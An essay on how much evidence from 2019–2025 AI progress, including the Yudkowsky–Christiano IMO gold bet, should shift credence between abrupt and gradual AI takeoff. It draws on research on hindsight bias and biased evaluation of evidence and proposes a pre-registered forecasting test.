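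Later replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a fairly large effect, averaging 0.6 standard deviations. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 found no such effect, and Seda and colleagues concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain. It may also differ between students reading about an obscure war and people who have argued about AI for twenty years, who might remember their views better or have more reason to misremember them.

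Hindsight could distort the symmetry argument in either direction. Suppose that in 2018 a careful person would have given smooth progress a probability of 0.50 if takeoff will be abrupt and 0.70 if it will be gradual. Suppose also that hindsight doubles the odds, as it did on average in the first experiment. (Fischhoff didn't ask for probabilities conditional on a theory, so this is only an illustration.) Starting from 0.5, credence in abrupt takeoff changes as follows:

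| Where hindsight inflates the probability of smooth progress | If abrupt | If gradual | Credence in abrupt takeoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| On the abrupt view only | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| On the gradual view only | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| On both views | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.45 |

If a believer in abrupt takeoff overrates how well his own view predicted smooth progress, but not how well gradualism did, he will barely lower his confidence in abrupt takeoff. A gradualist who overrates only his own view's forecast will raise his confidence too much. If both forecasts look more accurate than they were, the evidence seems weaker than it is.

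### Rating the evidence

People also judge evidence by whether it supports what they already believe. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave the classic demonstration in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. From 151 Stanford students, they chose 24 who firmly supported the death penalty and 24 who firmly opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't, along with criticisms of each study and replies to them.

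The students rated how convincing the studies were on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 1.4 and the other −1.8. Opponents rated them −2.1 and 0.1. After reading both, supporters said they had come to favour the death penalty more, and opponents said they had come to favour it less.

Later studies have reproduced the pattern of ratings more consistently than the changes of attitude. In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2014), people who believed that violent video games have harmful effects rated a study finding an effect at 4.7 and a study finding none at 3.2, while sceptics rated them at 3.4 and 4.2. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the death penalty experiment and found a similar pattern of ratings. Because the 1979 experiment had no control group, they also randomly assigned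 people different mixes of studies so that they could compare the groups. They found no sign that contrary evidence hardens people's views. According to a later list of corrections, switching from two studies against deterrence to two in favour moved supporters 0.68 points and opponents 0.23 points, both in the direction of the evidence, although the effects on opponents couldn't be distinguished from zero. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had also found that real polarisation was infrequent.

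Giving a study a lower rating because you disagree with its result can be reasonable. Suppose you are 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and you think a given study has a 70% chance of being sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. If the study finds no deterrence, you should lower the chance that it is sound to 46%. If it finds deterrence, you should raise it to 79%. So two people with different views can reasonably disagree about the quality of the same study.

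But your credence should still fall from 0.90 to 0.72, because the study had a 22% chance of finding no deterrence if the death penalty deters and a 78% chance if it doesn't. Those percentages already allow for your doubts about the study, so someone who stays at 0.90 because he thinks the study is probably unsound has counted his doubts twice. If a second study of the same kind finds deterrence, your credence should return to 0.90 and go no higher. Similarly, a believer in abrupt takeoff who is shown a smooth graph may trust it less than a gradualist would, but if he expected jumps, he should still become somewhat less confident.

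Selective scrutiny is hard to notice because each objection can be sound. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith had 54 students evaluate arguments on both sides of seven political and social issues. The students spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their views and thought of more ways to refute them. Similarly, a believer in abrupt takeoff could list many real defects in smooth benchmark graphs without looking for comparable defects in AlphaGo's apparent jump. Yudkowsky did better with EfficientZero. He helped to check its headline figure even though it favored his view.

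### Considering the opposite result

Telling people to be fair doesn't help much. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared that instruction with a more specific one in two experiments involving 150 people in total. The first again used studies of the death penalty. They asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider, as they evaluated each study, whether they would have given it the same rating if it had produced the opposite result. In the second, participants tested an impression of someone's personality, a task in which people tend to ask questions that fit what they already believe. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the instruction to be fair did. Materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable also reduced the bias.

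This is the symmetry test in experimental form. A reader who would have accepted a graph showing a jump can't reject a smooth one made with the same benchmarks and method on the grounds that benchmarks are unreliable.

This result is compatible with Fischhoff's second experiment, where people couldn't answer as if they didn't know the outcome, because the tasks were different. Fischhoff asked people to recover a state of mind they no longer had, while Lord, Lepper and Preston asked them to imagine a specific alternative result for a study that was still in front of them. This suggests that "What would you have said about jumps in 2018?" is a poor way to ask about symmetry. It is probably better to take a particular piece of evidence and ask, "Would you accept this method if the graph had a jump in it?"

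We shouldn't expect too much from considering the opposite. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two explanations of why it works. People may split the difference between the two possibilities, or they may become less certain and settle on a middle answer. Either would moderate people who were confident for good reasons as well as people who were biased. The technique can also change some judgments but not others. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had seen a high rating of a supplier's past performance gave somewhat lower scores for cost if they first considered the opposite (5.75 instead of 6.21), but their scores for service didn't reliably change.

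In the 1984 experiments, researchers could also compare groups of people who had received different instructions. Nobody can do this in the takeoff dispute. Only Yudkowsky can say how he would have rated a jagged graph, and he has already seen the smooth one, which may affect his answer.

### What experts do when they lose

Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, avoided part of this problem by questioning experts before the outcome was known. In work collected in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked specialists how confident they were in their own view of the situation, and how likely various political outcomes were if that view was correct and if a rival view was correct. These answers determine how much each expert's confidence should change after any outcome. Once the outcome was known, Tetlock asked them again how confident they were.

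Suppose an expert is 80% confident in his own view, and says that an event has a 20% chance if he is right and an 80% chance if his rival is right. If the event happens, his odds should go from 4:1 to even, and his confidence from 80% to 50%. If his confidence only falls to 75%, he has made a sixth of the change he committed himself to.

Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts succeeded raised their confidence roughly as much as their earlier answers required. Those whose forecasts failed generally lowered their confidence by much less than they should have. To explain the failures, some said that the predicted outcome had almost happened. Others said that it would still happen later, that a shock from outside politics had spoiled the forecast, or that the conditions they had assumed never came about.

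Any of these can be true. In 1995 Quebec voters rejected a proposal for sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4%, so someone who had predicted that Canada would break up could fairly say that it had been close. But in a 1998 paper on such near misses, Tetlock found that experts used this excuse selectively. They accepted stories in which their failed predictions nearly came true, but resisted stories in which their successful ones nearly failed. The excuse is an honest correction only from someone who is also willing to admit that a successful prediction nearly failed.

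Both sides of the takeoff dispute can say that only their timing was wrong. Believers in abrupt takeoff can say that the jump is still to come, and gradualists whose forecasts of rapid economic growth haven't come true can say the same about growth. These aren't necessarily excuses, since both views are mainly about future events. But people who set no deadline can defend either view this way indefinitely. Believers who thought there was a real chance of a jump before 2020 have to count its absence against their view, even if takeoff turns out to be abrupt in 2030.

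As far as the published exchanges show, nobody in the takeoff dispute gave Tetlock's pair of probabilities for 2019–2024 in advance. Critics therefore have to reconstruct them in hindsight, and these reconstructions are subject to the problems that Fischhoff found.

### When it matters that the theory came second

People often give a theory more credit for predicting something in advance than for fitting it afterwards, but it's not obvious why they should. A likelihood ratio depends only on how probable the observation is under each hypothesis. If the gradual view makes smooth progress probable, it does so whether somebody worked this out in 2018 or in 2025.

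Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, two philosophers of science, offer an answer in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). They imagine two scientists. One forms a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest. The other sees all the data and constructs a theory to fit them, which philosophers call accommodation. All data contain some noise, and a sufficiently flexible theory can fit the noise as well as the pattern. Such a theory is overfitted, and it does badly on new data. The first scientist can't have fitted the noise in data she hadn't seen, so her successful prediction gives us some evidence that she didn't overfit, which we don't have for the second scientist.

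But if we know how the second scientist chose her theory, and her method guarded against overfitting, Hitchcock and Sober see no reason to trust the theory less because she saw the data first. It may even be better, because she used more data to choose it.

One such method is the Akaike criterion. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model assigns to the data, and subtracts 1 for every number the modeller could adjust. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its height and its slope. Two lines that meet at a breakpoint have four, which are a height, two slopes and the date of the break. If the broken line improves the logarithm by 1.5, the extra penalty of 2 outweighs the gain, and we should expect the straight line to predict better. If the improvement is 5, we should prefer the broken line. The calculation is the same whether the modeller drew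 the lines before or after the data came in. Epoch AI guarded against the same risk when it compared several shapes of curve by how well they predicted data left out of the fit.

Most theories in the takeoff dispute are stated in words, so nobody can count their adjustable numbers. Someone who claims that "progress jumps in fields where few people work" or "general ability arrives when the last gear is added" can decide later what counts as few people or as the last gear. We can use the date of a prediction to check whether its terms were adjusted to fit later results, which is hard to tell from the theory itself. If someone wrote down in 2018 what he meant by a crowded field, we know he didn't adjust that meaning to suit the results of 2020.

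### Two remarks from 2021

Both sides recognised the problem in 2021. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that his account of Go, in which a large laboratory took over from individual programmers, was too much of a retrodiction to earn him credit. A retrodiction is a claim, made after an event, that one's theory would have predicted it.

He was right not to claim credit, for reasons that are fairly clear by Hitchcock and Sober's standard. His explanation had several parts he could have adjusted: whether to measure skill in stones or Elo points, how much to subtract for better hardware, and what makes a field thin. Some of these had outside support. His graph of progress in stones, for example, dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. But the general claim, that features of a technology jump around when nobody is optimising them, comes from an essay of February 2018, after both AlphaGo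 and AlphaGo Zero. He therefore didn't invent the claim to deal with GPT-3 or EfficientZero, but he could have invented it to deal with Go.

The account may well still be the correct explanation of what happened, and if so, Go wouldn't count heavily against gradual takeoff. Even then, the account couldn't also count as a success for Christiano's view.

In the comments on the exchange, Yudkowsky said that trends might continue or might break, but that this applied only to graphs extended into the future, because "in hindsight somebody will always be able to draw a straight-line graph". You find out only afterwards which graph to draw. He made a related point in his notes on Christiano's essay, where he guaranteed that after any fast takeoff, people would be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the final one. They might even say this about GPT-3. In his view, anyone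 who searches hard enough can find some sense in which a precursor existed.

This is a good reason to distrust smooth graphs chosen after the fact. But "always" is too strong, because some jumps remain even on a favourable graph. Christiano tried fairly hard to make Go look continuous, and his best guess was still that it came about ten years ahead of trend. The *Great Eastern* was more than ten years ahead of even the most favourable curve for ship size. So a trend that can be made smooth is at least slightly different from one that can't.

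The remark applies equally to jumps that people pick out afterwards. Yudkowsky predicts that critics will find precursors whatever happens. If any history will contain things that look like precursors, it will probably also contain things that look like sudden breakthroughs, and he should be equally suspicious of those.

Christiano explained in the same comments that he was pressing for forecasts because he wanted their discussion in five years to be better than both of them saying "in hindsight this looks like evidence for my view". He also suspected that when Yudkowsky looked back on his correct predictions, he would often find that his opponents had never disagreed with them. This is Fischhoff's third experiment applied to the takeoff debate, since someone who remembers his own success may also be wrong about what the other side expected.

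### Telling clarification from repair

People can fairly explain what they meant by an old prediction, because old texts are vague, critics misread them, and authors may not notice an ambiguity until events make it matter. Still, three questions help separate a clarification from a revision made with hindsight.

A new interpretation of an old prediction should be one that a reader could have reached before anyone knew the outcome. Finding a passage that supports it isn't enough. The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky runs to hundreds of pages, and a determined reader could find support there for several incompatible forecasts. One could borrow Fischhoff's design and show the relevant passages to people who don't follow AI, telling some that jumps followed, others that progress was smooth, and the rest nothing about the outcome. They would all then say what they think the author expected.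 The answers from the people who were told nothing would be the fairest reading.

Someone who reinterprets an old prediction should apply the same reading to cases that favour him. Yudkowsky's reply that progress below the threshold is not evidence about takeoff is fairly old, since he set aside Engelbart's failure on similar grounds in 2008. But it fails this test as long as he counts AlphaGo as evidence. Christiano's restriction to crowded fields comes closer to passing, but he took credit for an unremarkable result in a field he had called thin.

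One test of a reinterpreted prediction is whether it makes its holder give up a past success or commits him to an outcome that could still fail to happen. For example, Yudkowsky rejected Christiano's picture of an abrupt takeoff with growth of 3,000% a year, since he expects ordinary growth right up to the end. If world output doubles over four years first, he can't say that he had expected something like it. By contrast, "there may or may not be jumps before takeoff" is compatible with every result. An author who is only correcting a misquotation doesn't need to pass this test, but he should be able to point to the sentence that the critic got wrong.

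Someone whose reading fails all three tests could still be right about takeoff, but he has moved to a different hypothesis, which should start with the credence it had before the evidence. Suppose that in 2018 a believer gave abrupt takeoff a credence of 0.5, with 0.3 on a version with many early jumps and 0.2 on a version with quiet, steady early years. Smooth progress has a probability of 0.3 on the jumpy version, and 0.7 on both the quiet version and the gradual view. After smooth progress, the jumpy version falls to about 0.16 and the quiet one rises to 0.24, so his total credence in abrupt takeoff falls to 0.40. He is now right to say that if takeoff is abrupt, it is probably of the quiet kind. But if he says he meant the quiet version all along and stays at 0.5, he has given it the 0.3 he used to give the jumpy version.

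## Forecasts stated in advance and the size of the update

If two people write down how likely an event is before it can happen, nobody has to guess afterwards what they would have said. Their probabilities determine how far the odds between their views should move, depending on whether the event happens. Yudkowsky and Christiano did this for one well-defined question, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025.

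The IMO is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Each problem is worth seven points, and the score needed for gold varies from year to year.

### How they arrived at the numbers

The forecasts came from the comments on Yudkowsky and Christiano's exchange in November 2021. Yudkowsky suspected that he was more optimistic than Christiano about theorem-proving programs, at least as a source of amazing demonstrations, and asked what Christiano expected them to be unable to do within five years. Christiano answered that an olympiad gold medal was significantly more than five years away.

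Yudkowsky thought the existing algorithms looked odd and that the field might be missing one key trick, as computer Go had been before AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search. He said he wouldn't be surprised by shocking headlines in 2023 and an olympiad win in 2024. Christiano put the chance of a win by 2024 at about 1%, then 2%, and the chance by the end of 2025 at below 4%. He expected extra spending and easy improvements to produce a lot of progress, but not enough for a win that soon.

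Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore both treated early olympiad success as a sign of Yudkowsky's picture, in which a field can advance suddenly and people can't reliably rule out developments more than about two years ahead. Yudkowsky proposed that the early sign of Christiano's world would be huge growth in world output. He also asked whether Christiano would count an early olympiad win as evidence against his own view, or would say afterwards that of course it happened once somebody spent money on bigger models. Christiano said an early win would surprise him.

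When someone mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus gave the event about 8% by 2025, Yudkowsky said "at least 16%". Christiano then went through ten years of olympiad papers and found that four correct answers out of six had been enough for gold more often than he remembered. He thought a very impressive program would probably fail in four of the ten years, might succeed with some luck in another four, and would have a real chance in the other two. Since an AI would get several attempts, he raised his forecast for gold to 8%.

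He kept 4% for what he considered a better test, whether an AI could solve the single hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. To avoid arguments about which problem was hardest, he defined it as problem 6, or as problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

Readers disagreed about whether solving the hardest problem was harder than winning gold. One pointed out that a suitable program could prove problem 3 from 2005 in a single line, and would have bet on the hardest problem being solved first. Another, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought gold was much easier. He wrote that a specialised program might score 35 points on the 2015 paper without coming close to solving problem 6.

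### What the numbers committed them to

In February 2022, Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded the final forecasts and how he would update on them. If you start out giving the two men's forecasts equal weight, the result should change it as follows:

| Outcome | Yudkowsky's probability | Christiano's probability | Odds of Yudkowsky's forecast multiply by | Weight on Yudkowsky's forecast afterwards |
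|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.16 | 0.08 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| No gold | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Christiano expressed this as one bit of credit for Yudkowsky if an AI won gold, and an eighth of a bit for himself if none did. (A bit is a doubling of the odds.)

Yudkowsky had said "at least" 16%, and Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want to claim more than a doubling of the odds if an AI won gold. Christiano asked him to name a higher number beforehand if so. At 30%, for example, a gold would have multiplied the odds by 3.75 in Yudkowsky's favour, but the absence of a gold would have multiplied them by 0.76, compared with 0.91 at 16%. Christiano emailed Yudkowsky and then treated the forecast as a flat 16%.

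Christiano also wrote that a gold might move his credence in hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That takes the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, so he must have thought gold about 2.3 times as probable if takeoff will be hard. Combined with his overall 8% probability of gold, this implies a probability of 13.3% if takeoff will be hard and 5.7% if it won't. He didn't say how far he would move if no AI won gold, but conservation of expected evidence implies that his credence should have fallen from 30% to 28.3%.

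He also said that a bronze or silver medal would not change his view. A gold in only some of the years, without a solution to the hardest problem, would shift it in the same direction as a full success, but somewhat less.

### Silver in 2024 and gold in 2025

In 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, contrasts this with the following year's result. In 2024 people first translated the problems by hand into formal mathematical language, and the systems then took minutes to solve one problem and up to three days for others. A participant in the discussion *AI achieves silver medal standard* expected the solving times to fall fairly quickly.

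Under Christiano's terms, a silver medal wasn't evidence for either side. The selection rule also mattered that year. The DeepMind systems solved four problems, including problem 6, which only a handful of contestants had solved. But because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, problem 3 was the one that counted under the rule, and the systems failed to solve it. Without a rule, people could have argued about whether the 4% event had happened.

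In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), exactly the threshold for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces the announcements. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed DeepMind's score. OpenAI had not entered through the IMO, and three former medallists graded its proofs. Both companies used language models that wrote ordinary prose proofs within the contest's time limit, without tools or internet access. Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6.

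Yudkowsky had given the event a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, and it happened. Christiano confirmed this, and the prediction market on the question resolved to yes. Christiano had also given a 4% chance to the hardest problem being solved. That did not happen, because problem 6 was combinatorics and therefore counted as the hardest. Yudkowsky had never given a probability for the hardest problem, so that outcome doesn't produce a likelihood ratio between them.

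Christiano had already offered some explanation a few days before the 2025 contest, on the page for Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He wrote that progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He thought his first, more extreme forecasts were an example of people overestimating the difficulty of tasks in their own field. He added that Yudkowsky had picked the topic on which they disagreed most, so Christiano's mistakes were likely to show up there. He also hoped Yudkowsky would say publicly how he would judge the bet. The published discussions of the bet don't show either man giving a new probability of hard takeoff after the result.

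The doubling may slightly overstate the update in Yudkowsky's favour. In 2021 Christiano also said that if an AI won gold, there was only about a 20% chance that it would solve all six problems. He guessed that Yudkowsky, who took seriously the idea of AI going straight past human level, would say 50%. If that guess was right, then solving only five problems was 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, times as probable on Christiano's view. The whole result, a gold with five problems, then multiplies the odds in Yudkowsky's favour by 2/1.6, or 1.25. But Yudkowsky never endorsed the 50%, so he isn't committed to it as he is to his own 16%.

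The two forecasts were also worded differently, with Yudkowsky's about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025 and Christiano's about an AI built before the contest. Christiano said in 2025 that he would have given about 10% to a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 contest problems until December. Comparing Yudkowsky's 16% with that 10% gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6.

### Whether the gold medal says anything about takeoff

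Christiano warned in 2022 that the question mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and little money had gone into theorem-proving, so a win for Yudkowsky would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. He also thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods. He at first suggested a win should double the weight people gave to Yudkowsky relative to himself, but later agreed it would be reasonable not to update much. One commenter would have updated by a factor of 1.05 for a win and 1.005 for a loss, because neither man had spent much effort on the question.

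These warnings are in tension with his move from 30% to 50% on hard takeoff. His reason was that a win would show AI to be limited more by how hard people try and by engineering effort than by gradual scaling. That bears on takeoff, but the way AI won the gold weakens the connection. By 2025 general reasoning models had attracted enormous effort, and the winning systems were language models of this kind. In 2021 Christiano had mainly worried about a specialised theorem-prover getting lucky on an easy exam paper.

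The contest was also a poor measure of how far AI had come. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team:

| Problem | Field | Difficulty rating | Solved by the gold-medal systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
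| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

Only one other paper since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems had been rated 50. A Google model had solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad by May 2025, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI concludes that the gold showed better reliability and hardly any new ability. The failure on problem 6 wasn't very informative either, because success would have required extremely rapid progress. An ordinary paper, with two problems rated around 35 or 40, would have provided better evidence.

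Gold also looks less abrupt when measured by time horizon. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* starts from OpenAI's o3 model, which could do 20-minute tasks 80% of the time. It adds three months for the time since o3's release and six for the delay between a model existing in the lab and its public release. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would have reached about 95 minutes by then, compared with the average of 90 minutes that contestants have per problem. This calculation was made after the result, so it shouldn't count as a forecast. But it shows how an event can come much sooner than people expected in 2021 and still be close to the 2025 trend.

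The outcome is therefore better evidence that AI arrived early than that it arrived abruptly. Christiano had expected to update on timing as well, writing that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

A factor of two on mathematics can shrink when applied to takeoff. Suppose Yudkowsky's model of theorem-proving has a 60% chance of being the better one if takeoff will be abrupt, and a 45% chance if it will be gradual. The probability of gold was then 0.60 × 0.16 + 0.40 × 0.08 = 0.128 on the abrupt view and 0.45 × 0.16 + 0.55 × 0.08 = 0.116 on the gradual view. The ratio is 1.1, which would move a credence of 0.30 in abrupt takeoff to 0.32. Christiano's numbers implied a much stronger connection between mathematics and takeoff. Given how the medal was won, a ratio closer to 1.1 seems more reasonable to me.

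### Christiano's eight bets

One bet at long odds can't settle much, as Christiano knew. In 2021 he described what a larger set would do. Suppose there are eight independent events, to each of which he gives 4% and Yudkowsky 12%. The possible results are:

| Events that happen | Probability on Christiano's view | Probability on Yudkowsky's view | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.36 | 2.0 for Christiano |
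| Exactly one | 0.24 | 0.39 | 1.6 for Yudkowsky |
| Two or more | 0.04 | 0.25 | 6.5 for Yudkowsky |

Each event that fails to happen multiplies the odds by 0.96/0.88 in Christiano's favour, so eight failures multiply them by (0.96/0.88)^8, or about 2. One success and seven failures multiply the odds by 3 × (0.88/0.96)^7, or about 1.6, in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano wrote 1.5, perhaps because he divided the 3 for one success by the 2 for eight failures instead of using the factor for seven.

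So a run of eight boring outcomes is worth as much as one olympiad gold.

They never put together such a set. Yudkowsky said it was hard to find anything he thought 75% likely and Christiano thought 25% likely, and hoped to find a few modest disagreements first. He had offered several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers, or such a training run before people had dealt with the danger from misaligned AI. He was willing to bet on milder versions, such as training runs costing $1 billion, and said that worldviews don't usually get falsified "so much as modestly undermined".

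### How far 2019–2024 should move anyone

In a 2025 comment on Byrnes's case for foom, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that gradualists had predicted massive investment in AI before it became overwhelmingly powerful. He said that proponents of abrupt takeoff had predicted almost nothing about investment, and that Yudkowsky at least had expected no large economic effects. Massive investment came, and Greenblatt put the update at something like 2:1 in favour of gradual takeoff, the estimate mentioned earlier. He said this would make little difference to anyone who had been very confident.

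Greenblatt gave his estimate after the money had been spent, so hindsight could have affected it. It also concerns investment, not smooth progress on benchmarks. In 2025, another reader went back to part of the 2021 exchange and reached a similarly mild verdict. He thought that Christiano looked slightly better on investment, revenue and coding, and that Yudkowsky had won on the olympiad.

For three possible ratios in favour of gradual takeoff, credence in abrupt takeoff changes as follows:

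| Credence beforehand | Ratio of 1.1 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Even with a ratio of 5, someone who started at 0.9 would still think abrupt takeoff is more likely than not. They would need a ratio of 9 to reach 0.5. Someone who started at 0.1 would change their credence little under any of the three ratios, because it was already low.

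The likelihood ratio from smooth progress can't exceed 1 divided by the probability of smooth progress on the abrupt view, because no probability can be above 1. A ratio of 2 requires that believers in abrupt takeoff gave smooth progress at most a 50% chance, and a ratio of 5 requires at most 20%. Nothing they wrote before 2020 commits them to an 80% chance of jumps or a stall, and some of it suggests that they expected quiet years. If they gave smooth progress 60% and gradualists gave it 75%, the ratio is 1.25, which lowers a credence of 0.5 in abrupt takeoff to 0.44.

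I think smooth benchmarks alone justify updating by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.5. Someone who predicted a jumpy phase, as Yudkowsky did in 2016, should update more. Investment justifies a separate and perhaps larger factor, but only for people whose version of the abrupt view made that investment unlikely.

### Evidence that arrives together

Multiplying all these factors would count some of the same evidence more than once. Smooth benchmarks might give 1.5, investment 2 and rising revenue another 2, for a product of 6. But laboratories used the investment to train the larger models that kept the benchmarks rising, and investors provided the money because they expected revenue. After you have learned one of these facts, the others are less surprising on either view.

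The likelihood ratio for a second observation should use its probability given the first. Suppose massive investment had a probability of 0.6 on the gradual view and 0.3 on the abrupt view, and fast revenue growth had the same probabilities. Multiplying the two ratios gives 4, but this treats the observations as independent. If fast revenue growth has a probability of 0.8 on the gradual view and 0.7 on the abrupt view once investment is massive, the second ratio is only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and the total is about 2.3.

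At the 2025 olympiad, for example, OpenAI and DeepMind both reached gold, and a third company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with a system that writes formal proofs. Nobody should double the odds three times for these results, because the teams faced the same unusually easy paper and the two language models were built with related techniques. The 2024 silver medal wasn't independent of the gold either. By the time the silver was reported, traders had raised the chance of gold to 69%. Anyone who moved towards Yudkowsky then had already made part of the update, and should have made only the rest in 2025.

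Christiano's eight bets have the same weakness if they are about related subjects. If all eight events were certain to happen together or not at all, eight failures would justify an update by a factor of only 1.09 instead of 2.

### Writing a test now

A test of takeoff views needs a measure, a window, a rule for what counts as a jump, and probabilities from both sides for every outcome. The following is one example. The measure could be the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has recently risen by about 14 points a year, and the window could be 2027 and 2028. The outcomes, checked in this order, might be:

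- **Jump:** a single release puts the record at least 14 points higher than the 14-point-a-year trend, continued from the previous record, would have predicted. That is a year ahead of trend.
- **Gradual speed-up:** there is no jump, but the record rises by more than 42 points over the two years.
- **On trend:** it rises by 14 to 42 points.
- **Stall:** it rises by less than 14 points.

Each side then fills in its column. These numbers are only an illustration:

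| Outcome | Chance if abrupt | Chance if gradual | Credence in abrupt takeoff, from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Gradual speed-up | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| On trend | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Stall | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.57 |

With these numbers, staying on trend is almost no evidence about abrupt takeoff, while a gradual speed-up counts clearly against it. People who argue only about "smooth progress" would treat these two outcomes as the same.

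A forecast also needs detailed rules for how it will be resolved. On Manifold, Christiano specified that the AI had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours, with no partial credit. Its makers had to choose the software and settings before seeing the problems, and could not make a hundred attempts and report only the one that won. If the grading was seriously unclear, he would resolve the question to his own probability that a jury would award gold. These rules meet some of the mathematician Terence Tao's objections. Tao pointed out that extra time, hints or a choice among many attempts could turn a student who might miss bronze into a reliable gold medallist, and he declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method had not been disclosed beforehand.

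Even so, traders on Manifold argued about whether a new model that solved the 2024 paper in 2025 would count, and Christiano had to clarify that only the 2025 contest was left. A test based on an index has a similar problem, because Epoch AI may revise old scores or run out of hard questions. The test should therefore specify an edition of the index and the conditions that would void the test.

It also helps to publish, before a result is known, how it should be interpreted. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) separated results that would generate hype from results that would show something new. Several thresholds are better than one, and *Hurtling through 2026* grades forecasts that come in easier and harder versions, including one on whether AI would solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad. Since Christiano's main prediction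 was about usefulness, the capability index needs to be paired with a measure of usefulness, such as the revenue AI companies earn from customers outside the industry.

Someone who believes that progress below the critical threshold is no evidence about takeoff can also take part by writing the same four numbers in both columns. If a jump comes in 2027, they can't then cite it as evidence for abrupt takeoff.
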